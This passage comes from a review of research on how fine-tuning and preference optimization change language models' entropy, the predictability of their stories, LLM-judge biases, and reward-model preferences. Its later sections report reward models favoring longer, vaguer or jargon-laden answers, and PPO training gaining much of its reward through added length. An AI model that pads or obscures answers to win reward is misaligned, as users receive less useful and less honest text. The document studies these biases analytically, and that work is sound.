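Cheng and colleagues define the entropy rate as the uncertainty about content once the length is known, divided by the length. But they estimate it by averaging the next-token entropy along each rollout, so the problem remains. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability between a short "Yes" and one fixed, long refusal. Knowing the length tells you which answer it is, so the uncertainty about content is zero. Yet both rollouts include the 1 bit of entropy from the opening choice, and dividing by length gives the short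 one a higher estimated rate.

Cheng and colleagues also cite graphs of entropy against position, which decline for base models and stay steadier for fine-tuned ones. These graphs show the average entropy of all tokens up to each position, so they respond slowly to late changes. A rollout with 2 bits per token for 100 tokens and none for the next 100 would still show an average of 1 bit at token 200.

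The graphs also leave out rollouts that have already finished. If half of a model's rollouts have a steady 3 bits per token and end after 50 tokens, while the other half have a steady 1 bit and run to 200, the curve drops from 2 bits to 1 after token 50, even though entropy stays constant within each rollout. If the short rollouts had the lower entropy, the curve would rise instead. Following only the rollouts that reach a given length would separate changes within rollouts from changes in which rollouts remain.

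Some of the positive correlations may come from answers that became incoherent. For instruction-tuned Llama on mathematics, the correlation was 0.69 with 5,000 candidate tokens. When the number of candidate tokens rose from 100 to 5,000, the branching factor barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.63, but generation perplexity rose from 1.74 to 4.95. This gap suggests that a few very long rollouts contain much of the entropy. The published values imply that the average answer grew by about 38 tokens and that the extra tokens had about 6.5 nats each, equivalent to a choice among more than 600 equally likely tokens. Incoherent text would produce that much uncertainty, but a more detailed solution hardly would. The estimate is rough because the standard error on the 4.95 is 1.5.

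Length can also reflect different behavior in the two kinds of model. Base models sometimes continue the text instead of answering, as with the prompt about Clara. They also often returned nothing for coding prompts that ended with the marker for closing a code block, so Cheng and colleagues removed the marker. In sentence completion, instruction-tuned models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of continuing the text.

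Worked examples make the task clearer, but base models given them often went on to write further questions and answers. A long rollout from a base model may therefore contain several extra problems, while one from a fine-tuned model is more likely to be a single detailed answer. On mathematics with worked examples, Gemma's canopy entropy was 2,560 nats for the base model and 17 for the fine-tuned one, so the two models were clearly not performing the same task.

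### From uncertain tokens to different meanings

High entropy matters little if the model is only choosing between synonyms, so Cheng and colleagues tested how closely a model's entropy rate tracks the variety of meanings in its answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their semantic diversity score D, between 0 and 1, is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers to a prompt.

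Their regression used 2,400 such scores, one for each combination of model and prompt. In outline, it was

log(D / (1 − D)) = 0.688 R + 1.323 R·F − 0.325 F + other terms

where D now stands for the expected score, R is the entropy rate in standard deviations, and F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The other terms adjust for length, task, prompt and model family, and they let the effect of length follow a curve that differs between base and fine-tuned models.

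The slope is 0.688 for base models and 0.688 + 1.323 = 2.011 for fine-tuned models, nearly three times as steep. A one-standard-deviation increase in entropy rate multiplies the odds D/(1 − D) by about 2.0 in a base model and 7.5 in a fine-tuned one. A shorter table in the main text gives slightly different slopes, 0.708 and 1.891 respectively.

The slope was steeper for fine-tuned models in every variant that Cheng and colleagues tried, but the ratio varied widely around the "nearly triples" reported in their abstract. It was 4.6 with a different embedding model and 5.2 with worked examples and an adapted regression. It fell to 1.7 when they replaced embeddings with a language model that judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing.

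Cheng and colleagues interpret the steeper slope as a more efficient conversion of uncertainty into meaning. The slope might instead be steeper because fine-tuned models usually have less entropy. Semantic diversity has a ceiling, so extra entropy may increase it most when entropy is low. If the left-hand side of the equation rose with the logarithm of entropy in the same way for both kinds of model, the curve would be four times as steep at 0.4 nats per token as at 1.6. Separate straight-line fits to the low-entropy and high-entropy models would then have different slopes even though both groups followed the same curve.

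Letting the regression fit a curve for entropy, as it already does for length, would help distinguish these explanations. So would lowering the base models' temperature until their entropy matched the fine-tuned models'. A steeper slope doesn't mean more varied answers. The coefficient on F is negative, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning lowering baseline semantic diversity.

### Long answers and factual accuracy

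None of these measures shows whether an answer contains more correct information, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly capture factuality. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated system split each biography into facts and checked them against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google Search. Its verdicts matched human annotators' 89 percent of the time.

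The share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses and concepts in music, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. The longer texts probably still contained far more correct facts in total, so the extra length was not just padding, but the added facts were somewhat less reliable.

Accuracy also varied with position. In the biographies, 97.1 percent of facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 92.0 percent in the second and 90.8 percent across all sentences after the first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls mainly because the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and less reliable knowledge later. Early mistakes do not seem to explain the decline, since the accuracy of later sentences hardly changed when the researchers introduced errors into the first sentence and let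 GPT-4o continue.

If so, entropy per token could rise in longer answers because the model is less certain of its facts, and a positive correlation between length and entropy rate might mean that longer answers are less accurate. This is a guess, since neither study measured entropy and accuracy on the same answers, but it illustrates why we can't use entropy to determine whether a long answer is informative. Zhao and colleagues studied only a finished chatbot, so their results do not show whether preference optimization changed the pattern.

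### Fine-tuning or preference alignment?

ICML lists the study under another title, *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, by Cheng, Tian and Xu. In that abstract, they attribute the reorganization of uncertainty to preference alignment, but in the later version they attribute it to fine-tuning. The later wording fits the experiment better because they compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, without SFT checkpoints in between, and so cannot isolate the effect of preference optimization.

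Even the label "preference alignment" is doubtful for Qwen. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the lightweight models largely by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. Qwen3-8B is probably one of these, so it could have inherited its entropy profile from a larger model. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of supervised training and reinforcement learning, and in one stage the developers deliberately kept entropy stable or rising.

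In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) controlled for length and compared the training stages separately, but they measured variety across answers instead of entropy within them. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B and cut all the answers to a given prompt to the same number of bytes. They then used a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, to compute the surprisal of each answer given the ones before it. If the tenth answer still has high surprisal after the other nine, the set is diverse. The score multiplies that remaining surprisal per byte by a measure of coherence, so that random text does not count as diversity.

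On 150 general prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT and 0.286 after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards left it almost unchanged, at 0.281. On 39 prompts from a novelty benchmark, the scores at the same four stages were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303. Part of the drop at SFT may come from the prompt format, because Khoriaty and colleagues used a chat template for every checkpoint except the base model. The SFT and DPO checkpoints both used the template, so DPO appears to reduce variety even among answers of equal length. But the answers stopped at 100 tokens, which is too short to test whether long answers stay informative.

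## How predictable each training stage's stories are to another model

A fall in a model's entropy does not show that its text has become easier for another model to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Its Twin* by measuring the surprisal of short stories from each training stage under a model that had not written them. They wanted to know whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also leads that model to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Because they compared successive checkpoints, their results separate the effect of preference optimization from that of SFT.

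### Stories and readers

The study examined OLMo-2 7B at its base, SFT, DPO and final reinforcement-learning stages, and Zephyr at its base (Mistral-7B), SFT and DPO stages.

In both families, the preferences came largely from other language models. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, followed by DPO on answers that GPT-4 had rated, with no human annotation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports using ratings from GPT-4o for OLMo-2.

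Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". Nik Khah and Bahreini used nucleus sampling with a temperature of 1.0 and p = 0.95, and limited each story to 220 tokens. Eleven OLMo-2 outputs were empty, which left 1,389 stories.

All the checkpoints received the prompt in the same plain format, without a chat template, so formatting cannot explain differences between stages. Omitting the template may understate the change in ordinary chatbot use, however, because Yun and colleagues found that templates make a model's stories more alike.

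Each family's base model scored the other family's stories, so Mistral-7B scored the OLMo-2 stories and the OLMo-2 base model scored the Zephyr stories. A story's score was its average surprisal per token, in nats.

### The first-token error

Nik Khah and Bahreini originally scored the stories without their prompts, which made short texts look unpredictable. Without a prompt, the first few tokens have very high surprisal because nothing before them indicates the topic, and a short text has few later tokens to lower the average. If the first token has a surprisal of 8 nats and every later token has 2, a 200-token story averages 2.03 nats per token, while a 10-token story averages 2.6. One OLMo-2 output was the single word "Silence" and scored 6.2.

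*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect of length in Wikipedia text scored with GPT-2. Two adjacent sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately, but 60.6 together. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so these values imply that the second sentence's average surprisal fell from 5.2 to about 3.7 nats per token once the model had read the first.

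To correct the error, Nik Khah and Bahreini put the original prompt, unchanged, before each story and averaged surprisal over the story's tokens only. This reduces the effect of length but does not remove it, because later tokens still have more context than earlier ones. If the trained models write longer stories, the added length could explain part of any fall in average surprisal.

### The drop at SFT

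| Stories written by | Surprisal to outside reader | Own family's final model minus its base model (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats per token | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower than base | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower than base | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower than base | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats per token | +0.243 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower than base | −0.139 |
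| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower than base | −0.325 |

The trained models' stories were more predictable to the outside model than the base models' were, and almost all of the change came at SFT. For Zephyr, average surprisal fell from 2.105 to 1.581 nats per token at SFT, with a drop for every prompt, and then rose to about 1.60 at DPO. For OLMo-2, it fell from 1.915 to about 1.74 at SFT and then rose to about 1.78 at DPO.

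DPO therefore reversed about a quarter of OLMo-2's drop. But the confidence intervals for the SFT and DPO drops overlap heavily, so the reversal may be noise. The safer conclusion is that DPO left the stories about as predictable to an outside base model as they were after SFT.

Two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, are too few to show that this pattern is usual. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage at which diversity falls depends on the training data, and they cite work by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which DPO caused the steepest drop in the diversity of stories. Diversity across answers differs from surprisal under another model, but its dependence on training data is still a reason not to generalize from these two families.

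The much larger drop for Zephyr may be due to the OLMo-2 base model. Walsh and colleagues included instruction data in the last part of OLMo-2's pretraining, so its stories may already have resembled a chatbot's, leaving SFT less to change. The same base model was used to measure how predictable Zephyr's stories were, and the instruction data may have made the trained models' style easier for it to predict. The study did not test either explanation.

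These results are averages over at most 220 tokens, and some of the stories stop mid-sentence. A 24 percent drop could come from a very predictable opening or from a smaller change at every token. The stage comparison reduces each story to one number, so it cannot show whether SFT or DPO changed how information is distributed within a story. The same data could yield full information profiles.

### More familiar to the same family

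Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured each story's surprisal under the final and base models of the family that generated it, then subtracted the base model's value from the final model's. A negative difference means that the final model predicts the story more easily than the base model does.

By this measure, the stories became more familiar at both SFT and DPO for all ten prompts in both families. From SFT to DPO, the measure fell by 0.45 nats per token for OLMo-2 and 0.19 for Zephyr, although the outside model's surprisal rose slightly.

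Both results can be true because DPO can change which of several equally plausible words a model chooses, making the text more predictable to the trained model without making it more predictable to an outside reader. Suppose a story could continue with "whispered" or "murmured", and both the outside reader and the family's base model give each word a probability of 0.2. The SFT model chooses each word half the time, and DPO trains the model to choose "whispered" 90 percent of the time. To the outside reader, either word still has a surprisal of 1.61 nats. Under the DPO model, the average surprisal is 1.20 nats for the SFT model's choices and 0.33 nats for its own.

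Surprisal to an outside reader equals the writer's entropy plus the writer's divergence from that reader. Any fall in entropy at DPO, like those measured earlier in both families, must therefore have come with a rise in divergence large enough to cancel it.

The own-family measure needs careful interpretation, because the writer's entropy cancels when one reader's surprisal is subtracted from the other's:

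average difference = KL(writer ‖ final) − KL(writer ‖ base)

The result therefore measures whether the writer's probabilities are closer to the final model's or the base model's. It cannot be negative when the base model is the writer, because the second term is then zero, and it cannot be positive when the final model is the writer. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 shifts these limits by at most about 0.05 nats per token. The signs at the two ends of training would therefore be much the same whatever the model had learned in training.

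Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge that self-scoring widens the gap between the first and last training stages, so they put more weight on OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories, which neither scoring model wrote. But OLMo-2's final model was trained from a DPO model, so we should expect the DPO stories to be closer to it than the SFT stories are. The result is good evidence that DPO substantially changed the model's word choices, but weaker evidence that the stories became more formulaic.

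Some of the added familiarity is common to both families. When Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated the subtraction with the other family's final and base models, the results correlated with the originals at 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. After they removed this shared component, 0.28 nats of the 0.45-nat fall between OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories remained. The shared component accounted for the other 0.17 nats, so DPO stories also seem somewhat easier for another trained chatbot to predict, even if not for an outside base model. Both families learned from ratings by OpenAI models, which may be one source of the shared style.

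### Do trained judges prefer predictable stories?

Several studies have found that language models used as judges favor text they find easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared how models and people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the models favored answers with lower perplexity under the judging model, and several did so more strongly than people, whether or not the judge had written the answer. The Vicuna models were among those several, and Tunstall and colleagues list a Vicuna model as trained with SFT alone, so favoring predictable text does not seem to require preference optimization.

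*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the writer's own model family than from other judges. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent, but the researchers do not treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), the automatic judge gave AI-written stories an average of 5.00 for "value" and human-written stories 4.65, while people's ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly.

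None of these studies followed a judge through training. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each of their seven checkpoints judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family, with 20 pairs per prompt. The two stories in a pair always came from different training stages. Since base models may not follow instructions, the researchers read the verdict from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaged over both orders of presentation. For each judge, they fitted

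p = a + b(s₁ − s₂) + c(log L₁ − log L₂)

where p is the probability of choosing the first story, s is average surprisal under the base model of the family that wrote the stories, and L is length. If b is negative, the judge prefers the more predictable story. If b becomes more negative during training, that preference has grown.

A judge that cannot compare stories would still produce probabilities, so the researchers also tested whether each judge could distinguish an intact story from the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to choose the intact story in at least 80 percent of 60 pairs, with a confidence interval entirely above 50 percent. The researchers asked each judge which story was "better" and, separately, which was "more creative".

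| Judge | b, "better" | b, "more creative" | Length slope c, "more creative" | Chose intact story, "better" | Chose intact story, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | −0.096 | 0.005 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | −0.058 | 0.078 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | −0.051 | 0.102 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | −0.054 | 0.108 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.121 | 97% | 88% |
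| Zephyr SFT | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 0.076 | 0.120 | 0.202 | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, so those slopes are the most trustworthy. They show no clear growth in preference for predictable stories. For OLMo-2's judges, the stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so the base judge's slope of −0.057 gives the more predictable story a 2.3-point advantage. This advantage had grown by only half a point by the final stage. Zephyr's DPO judge leaned towards the less predictable story, although the interval for its slope includes zero.

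The sample was small, so some growth could have gone undetected. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated upper bounds on that growth after seeing the results, and the largest was 2.7 points on an average pair. OLMo-2's original lean could therefore have roughly doubled without being detected. The intervals may also be too narrow because they are based on only ten prompts. The bounds compare each trained judge with its base model, so they do not separately limit what DPO added after SFT.

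The pair design also makes the direction of any preference hard to interpret. A base model's story is usually less predictable than a DPO model's, so a judge that prefers polished writing would appear to prefer predictable writing. When the researchers added the difference in training stage to the regression for longer stories, the "better" slopes of OLMo-2's DPO and final judges changed from negative to slightly positive. They therefore claim only that they did not detect a growing preference for predictable stories.

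This result is compatible with the findings of Wataoka and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues, who measured predictability with the judge itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini used base models, whose predictions may not reflect the style a judge learned in training. They also tested no model on stories from its own model family, where familiarity with the style would be greatest.

With the "more creative" question, both base models passed the scrambled-story test, but every trained judge failed. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". OLMo-2's trained judges mostly answered "A" regardless of order. Adding a chat template did not help. The other question contained a mistake ("The more better response is Response"), but the two SFT judges also passed when the grammar was corrected.

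Several judges became more sensitive to length or position. On the "more creative" question, the average difference between a judge's probabilities in the two display orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. The effect of length depended on the question. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges increasingly favored longer stories, with the length slope rising from 0.071 at base to 0.090 after SFT and 0.175 after DPO. If the slopes use natural logarithms, doubling a story's length raised the base judge's preference for it by about 5 points and the DPO judge's by about 12. OLMo-2's judges increasingly favored shorter stories, with the slope falling from −0.069 at base to −0.158 at the final stage. The 220-token limit complicates both results because it cut off the longest stories, and an unfinished ending could make a story look worse.

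### Changing predictability without changing quality

A better test would use pairs from one writer at one stage that differ in predictability but not in quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create such pairs with Zephyr's DPO model and twelve prompts, this time with limits high enough for stories to finish. They tried three methods:

- asking for a response with a probability below 10 percent
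- raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3
- generating several ordinary stories and selecting pairs that differed in surprisal

The two researchers required the less predictable stories to pass a quality check before running any judges. Together they rated four pairs of stories from a method on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which story in each pair was meant to be less predictable. Each of those stories had to score at least 3, and their median score had to be at least 4.

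| Method | Difference in surprisal (nats per token) | Ratings of stories meant to be less predictable | Ratings of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | −0.031 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Higher temperature | +0.768 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selection | +0.176 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking for an improbable story did not make the stories less predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the model turned to familiar melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms. A higher temperature raised surprisal, but it also makes unlikely words more common throughout a text, whether or not they fit what came before. One resulting story described a river that had not existed for centuries and was missing from the reader's map.

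Selecting pairs of stories by their gap in predictability avoids changing the sampling settings, but the largest measured gaps partly reflect chance. The researchers therefore chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, where it fell from 0.260 to 0.176 nats per token. For the quality check, they chose the pairs with the widest gaps. Two of the four less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, including a clock with a neon display that became a metal ball in the next sentence.

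Both methods that changed predictability therefore failed the quality check, and no judge read the pairs. A judge that preferred the more predictable stories might only have been choosing the coherent ones. These methods could not reliably produce good unpredictable stories from a small model. Unpredictable stories are not necessarily worse, though, since one received a 4.5 and the raters preferred it to its partner. Human-written stories with independent quality ratings, or stories from a stronger model, might provide the pairs the test needs.

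Nik Khah and Bahreini also ran a small test of whether surprisal can locate a fault within a text. They marked seven sentences where the logic failed in three of the broken stories, then measured the average surprisal of each sentence in those stories. Only one of the seven was in the most surprising quarter of its story, compared with about two expected by chance. Openings and strange premises had some of the highest values. Three stories are too few for a firm conclusion, but a sentence made of predictable words can still contradict the rest of its story.

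## Preference for familiar wording and padding in raters and reward models

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested small models as judges, but the preferences that shape a chatbot come from human raters, larger models or reward models trained on many thousands of judgments. If these raters or models favor predictable or padded text, preference optimization will push the chatbot towards writing that way.

### Typicality bias in human ratings

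The main evidence on predictable text comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that raters favor familiar text, which they call typicality bias, and that this is one reason chatbots keep giving nearly the same joke or story. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each.

To separate familiarity from accuracy, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and measured how probable a base model found each answer. Then they fitted

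log(P / (1 − P)) = α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

where P is the probability that the first answer has the higher helpfulness rating and ℓ is an answer's average log probability per token. Since ℓ is average surprisal with the sign reversed, a positive α means that raters tend to favor the answer with lower surprisal to an outside reader.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reader and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The published values imply that the difference between paired answers had a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token. An answer more typical than its rival by that amount would win about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were equally typical. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

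This tendency is clear but moderate, and familiarity may not be its only cause. If two answers are equally correct but one is clumsy or hard to follow, that one would probably have higher surprisal and a lower helpfulness rating even if raters had no preference for familiar wording. Length may also contribute, because longer texts tend to have lower average surprisal and raters may prefer them for their extra content. Adding length and coherence to the regression would show how much of α remains.

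*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader test with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The pairs were not matched on correctness, so some of the agreement could come from base models assigning higher probability to true statements than to false ones. In one of the datasets, the preference labels came from GPT-4 instead of people.

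### From a bias to a sharper distribution

Zhang and colleagues then derived what typicality bias would do during training. They wrote the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α times its log probability under the reference model:

reward = usefulness + α log(reference probability)

The ideal solution given earlier multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). Because exp((α/β) log p) equals p to the power α/β, the bias becomes an exponent:

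new probability = (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness/β) / Z

With any positive α, the exponent is above 1, so training favors answers that were already likely under the reference model. For example, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of 6. Two equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 60 and 40 percent then end up at about 92 and 8 percent, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.97 to 0.40 bits.

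This derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the regression estimates α from the average log probability per token. If the bias applies to the average, the exponent for answers of N tokens is only 1 + α/(βN). With the same illustrative values, two ten-token answers would move from 60 and 40 percent to about 65 and 35, while two 200-token answers would stay at about 60 and 40.

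The bias could still matter for long answers that differ clearly in style. If one answer averages 0.6 nats less surprisal per token than another, its reward is 0.3 higher, and training multiplies its relative probability by exp(3), or about 20. If the bias works this way, it would move a model towards a more conventional style without reducing its output to a single answer within that style.

The derivation also uses the same model to measure typicality and to serve as the reference for training. In practice, the reference is usually the SFT model. If raters favor text that has high probability under a base model, the formula multiplies the SFT probability by the base probability to the power α/β, so the resulting distribution is not necessarily a sharper version of the SFT model's.

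Typicality bias can change an answer's information profile indirectly, although it doesn't directly reward a particular one. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a nat of surprisal lowers the reward by the same amount whether it comes at the beginning or the end, in one peak or spread over ten words. But suppose two openings are equally likely, and one leads to a single fixed continuation while the other leads to four equally likely ones. Raising the probability of each full answer to an exponent of 2 and renormalizing increases the probability of the first opening from 50 to 80 percent. Much of the narrowing therefore happens at the opening, even though both openings were equally familiar.

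If typicality bias were strong in practice, text should become more predictable to a base model during preference optimization. Nik Khah and Bahreini found no such increase between SFT and DPO, although the preferences in their two model families came largely from language models, not people. Low variety is also not a reliable sign of typicality bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that SFT alone can leave a model less or more varied than the data it imitates.

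### Familiar wording in reward models

Reward models may also score familiar wording higher. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to single tokens with how common the words are in English. On a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten scored common words higher, but only two clearly did after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. On a prompt about the "worst" thing, the same control raised the number of models favoring common words from seven to eight. Word frequency is a crude measure of surprisal, since a rare word can be the obvious one in context.

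*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each complete answer was under one chat model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with scores from five reward models. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular chat models. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so reward models favor the style of some chat models and penalize that of others. Because the comparison subtracts what the models have in common, it cannot show whether rewards favor generally predictable text. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found the same kind of bias in three critic models that check mathematics, which more often judged a solution wrong when its perplexity was high.

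### Longer and vaguer answers

Padding is easier to test than familiarity because researchers can add it to an existing answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) altered answers in five ways, making them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more agreeable to the user or vaguer. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one of these features, then rewrote the result to weaken it. The two rewrites were compared with each other, instead of with the original, so that both sides would carry traces of the rewriting.

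The study collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature, and scored the same pairs with four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, while the human majority chose it only 33.7 percent of the time. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for the human majority. They chose the vaguer answer about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Vagueness is separate from length here because the instructions asked for a specific version of roughly the same length.

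The human figure for length is less reliable than it looks. Excluding ties and split votes left 89 pairs, and the published agreement score implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six of them. The raters for vagueness were unanimous on more than half, but they were three of the researchers.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward models to keep rejecting that answer. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

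| Feature | Change in how often reward models choose the altered answer | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreeableness | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

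The correction worked well for vagueness and jargon. It also made the reward models choose longer answers less often, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed better with people about which longer answers to choose. A reward model can choose the longer answer at the right overall rate and still choose it in the wrong pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the effect on generated text is unknown.

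### Repetition, filler and useful detail

Longer answers can add padding, new information or both. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats length and verbosity as separate biases, using "verbosity" only for a preference for needless detail or repetition. Even the length pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mix padding with new information. In one sample pair, the base answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is wordier, but it also adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol.

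*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared different ways of lengthening an answer, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. An answer pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost to ordinary answers. Answers that covered the relevant points more thoroughly won, and human raters also chose them over ordinary answers 61.6 percent of the time, but chose concise answers only 10.8 percent of the time. People therefore seem to dislike added words in one study and like them in the other, most likely because the added words served different purposes.

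| Added text | Likely surprisal of the added tokens | Added facts | Observed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Near zero once the copying is clear | None | GPT-4 prefers the original |
| Generic filler | Low to moderate | Few | Reward models lean towards longer rewrites, people against them |
| Useful detail | Often higher, especially for names and numbers | Many, if correct | GPT-4 and people prefer it |

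The entries in the surprisal column are expectations, since neither study measured surprisal. Hu and colleagues reported a "conditional entropy" for each answer, but they calculated it with a matrix-based method from quantum mechanics, so it is not comparable with surprisal per token.

Repetition also shows the limits of the typicality regression. Suppose a 100-token answer averages 2 bits per token, and a repeated copy adds 100 tokens at 0.05 bits each. The total rises from 200 to 205 bits, but the average falls to about 1.03. With α = 0.57, the regression would give the repeated answer 1.47 times the odds of winning, although GPT-4 rejected such answers and people presumably would too. If the bias applied to the probability of the whole answer instead, every added token would count against it, so padding would lower an answer's odds. Neither version of typicality bias can explain a general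 preference for long answers.

### How length drove reward

In early open RLHF systems, longer answers accounted for much of the apparent progress. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. They grouped the answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token bands, and compared the average reward within each band, where a gain could not come from a shift to much longer answers.

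| Setting | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions with human preferences) | 2% |
| RLCD (dialogue with synthetic preferences) | 27% |
| Stack (technical questions with upvotes) | 53% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, it won 64 percent, compared with 63 percent for PPO. The judges were OpenAI models imitating human preferences, and they may have favored length. But training changed more than length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48 percent of comparisons, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained model.

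Each comparison starts from the SFT model, so preference optimization caused the growth in length. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. However, the banding method attributes any benefit of longer answers to length, even when the benefit comes from additional facts, so it does not show that the extra 130 tokens were padding.

DPO also lengthens answers. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, and average length rose from 204 to 283 words in the 7B model and from 184 to 267 in the 70B model. Against a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points for the 7B model and 8.3 for the 70B. When Hu and colleagues instead used GPT-4 answers about as long as each model's own, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after length matching, a more favorable result than in the earlier PPO experiments.

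### Controlling length in training and evaluation

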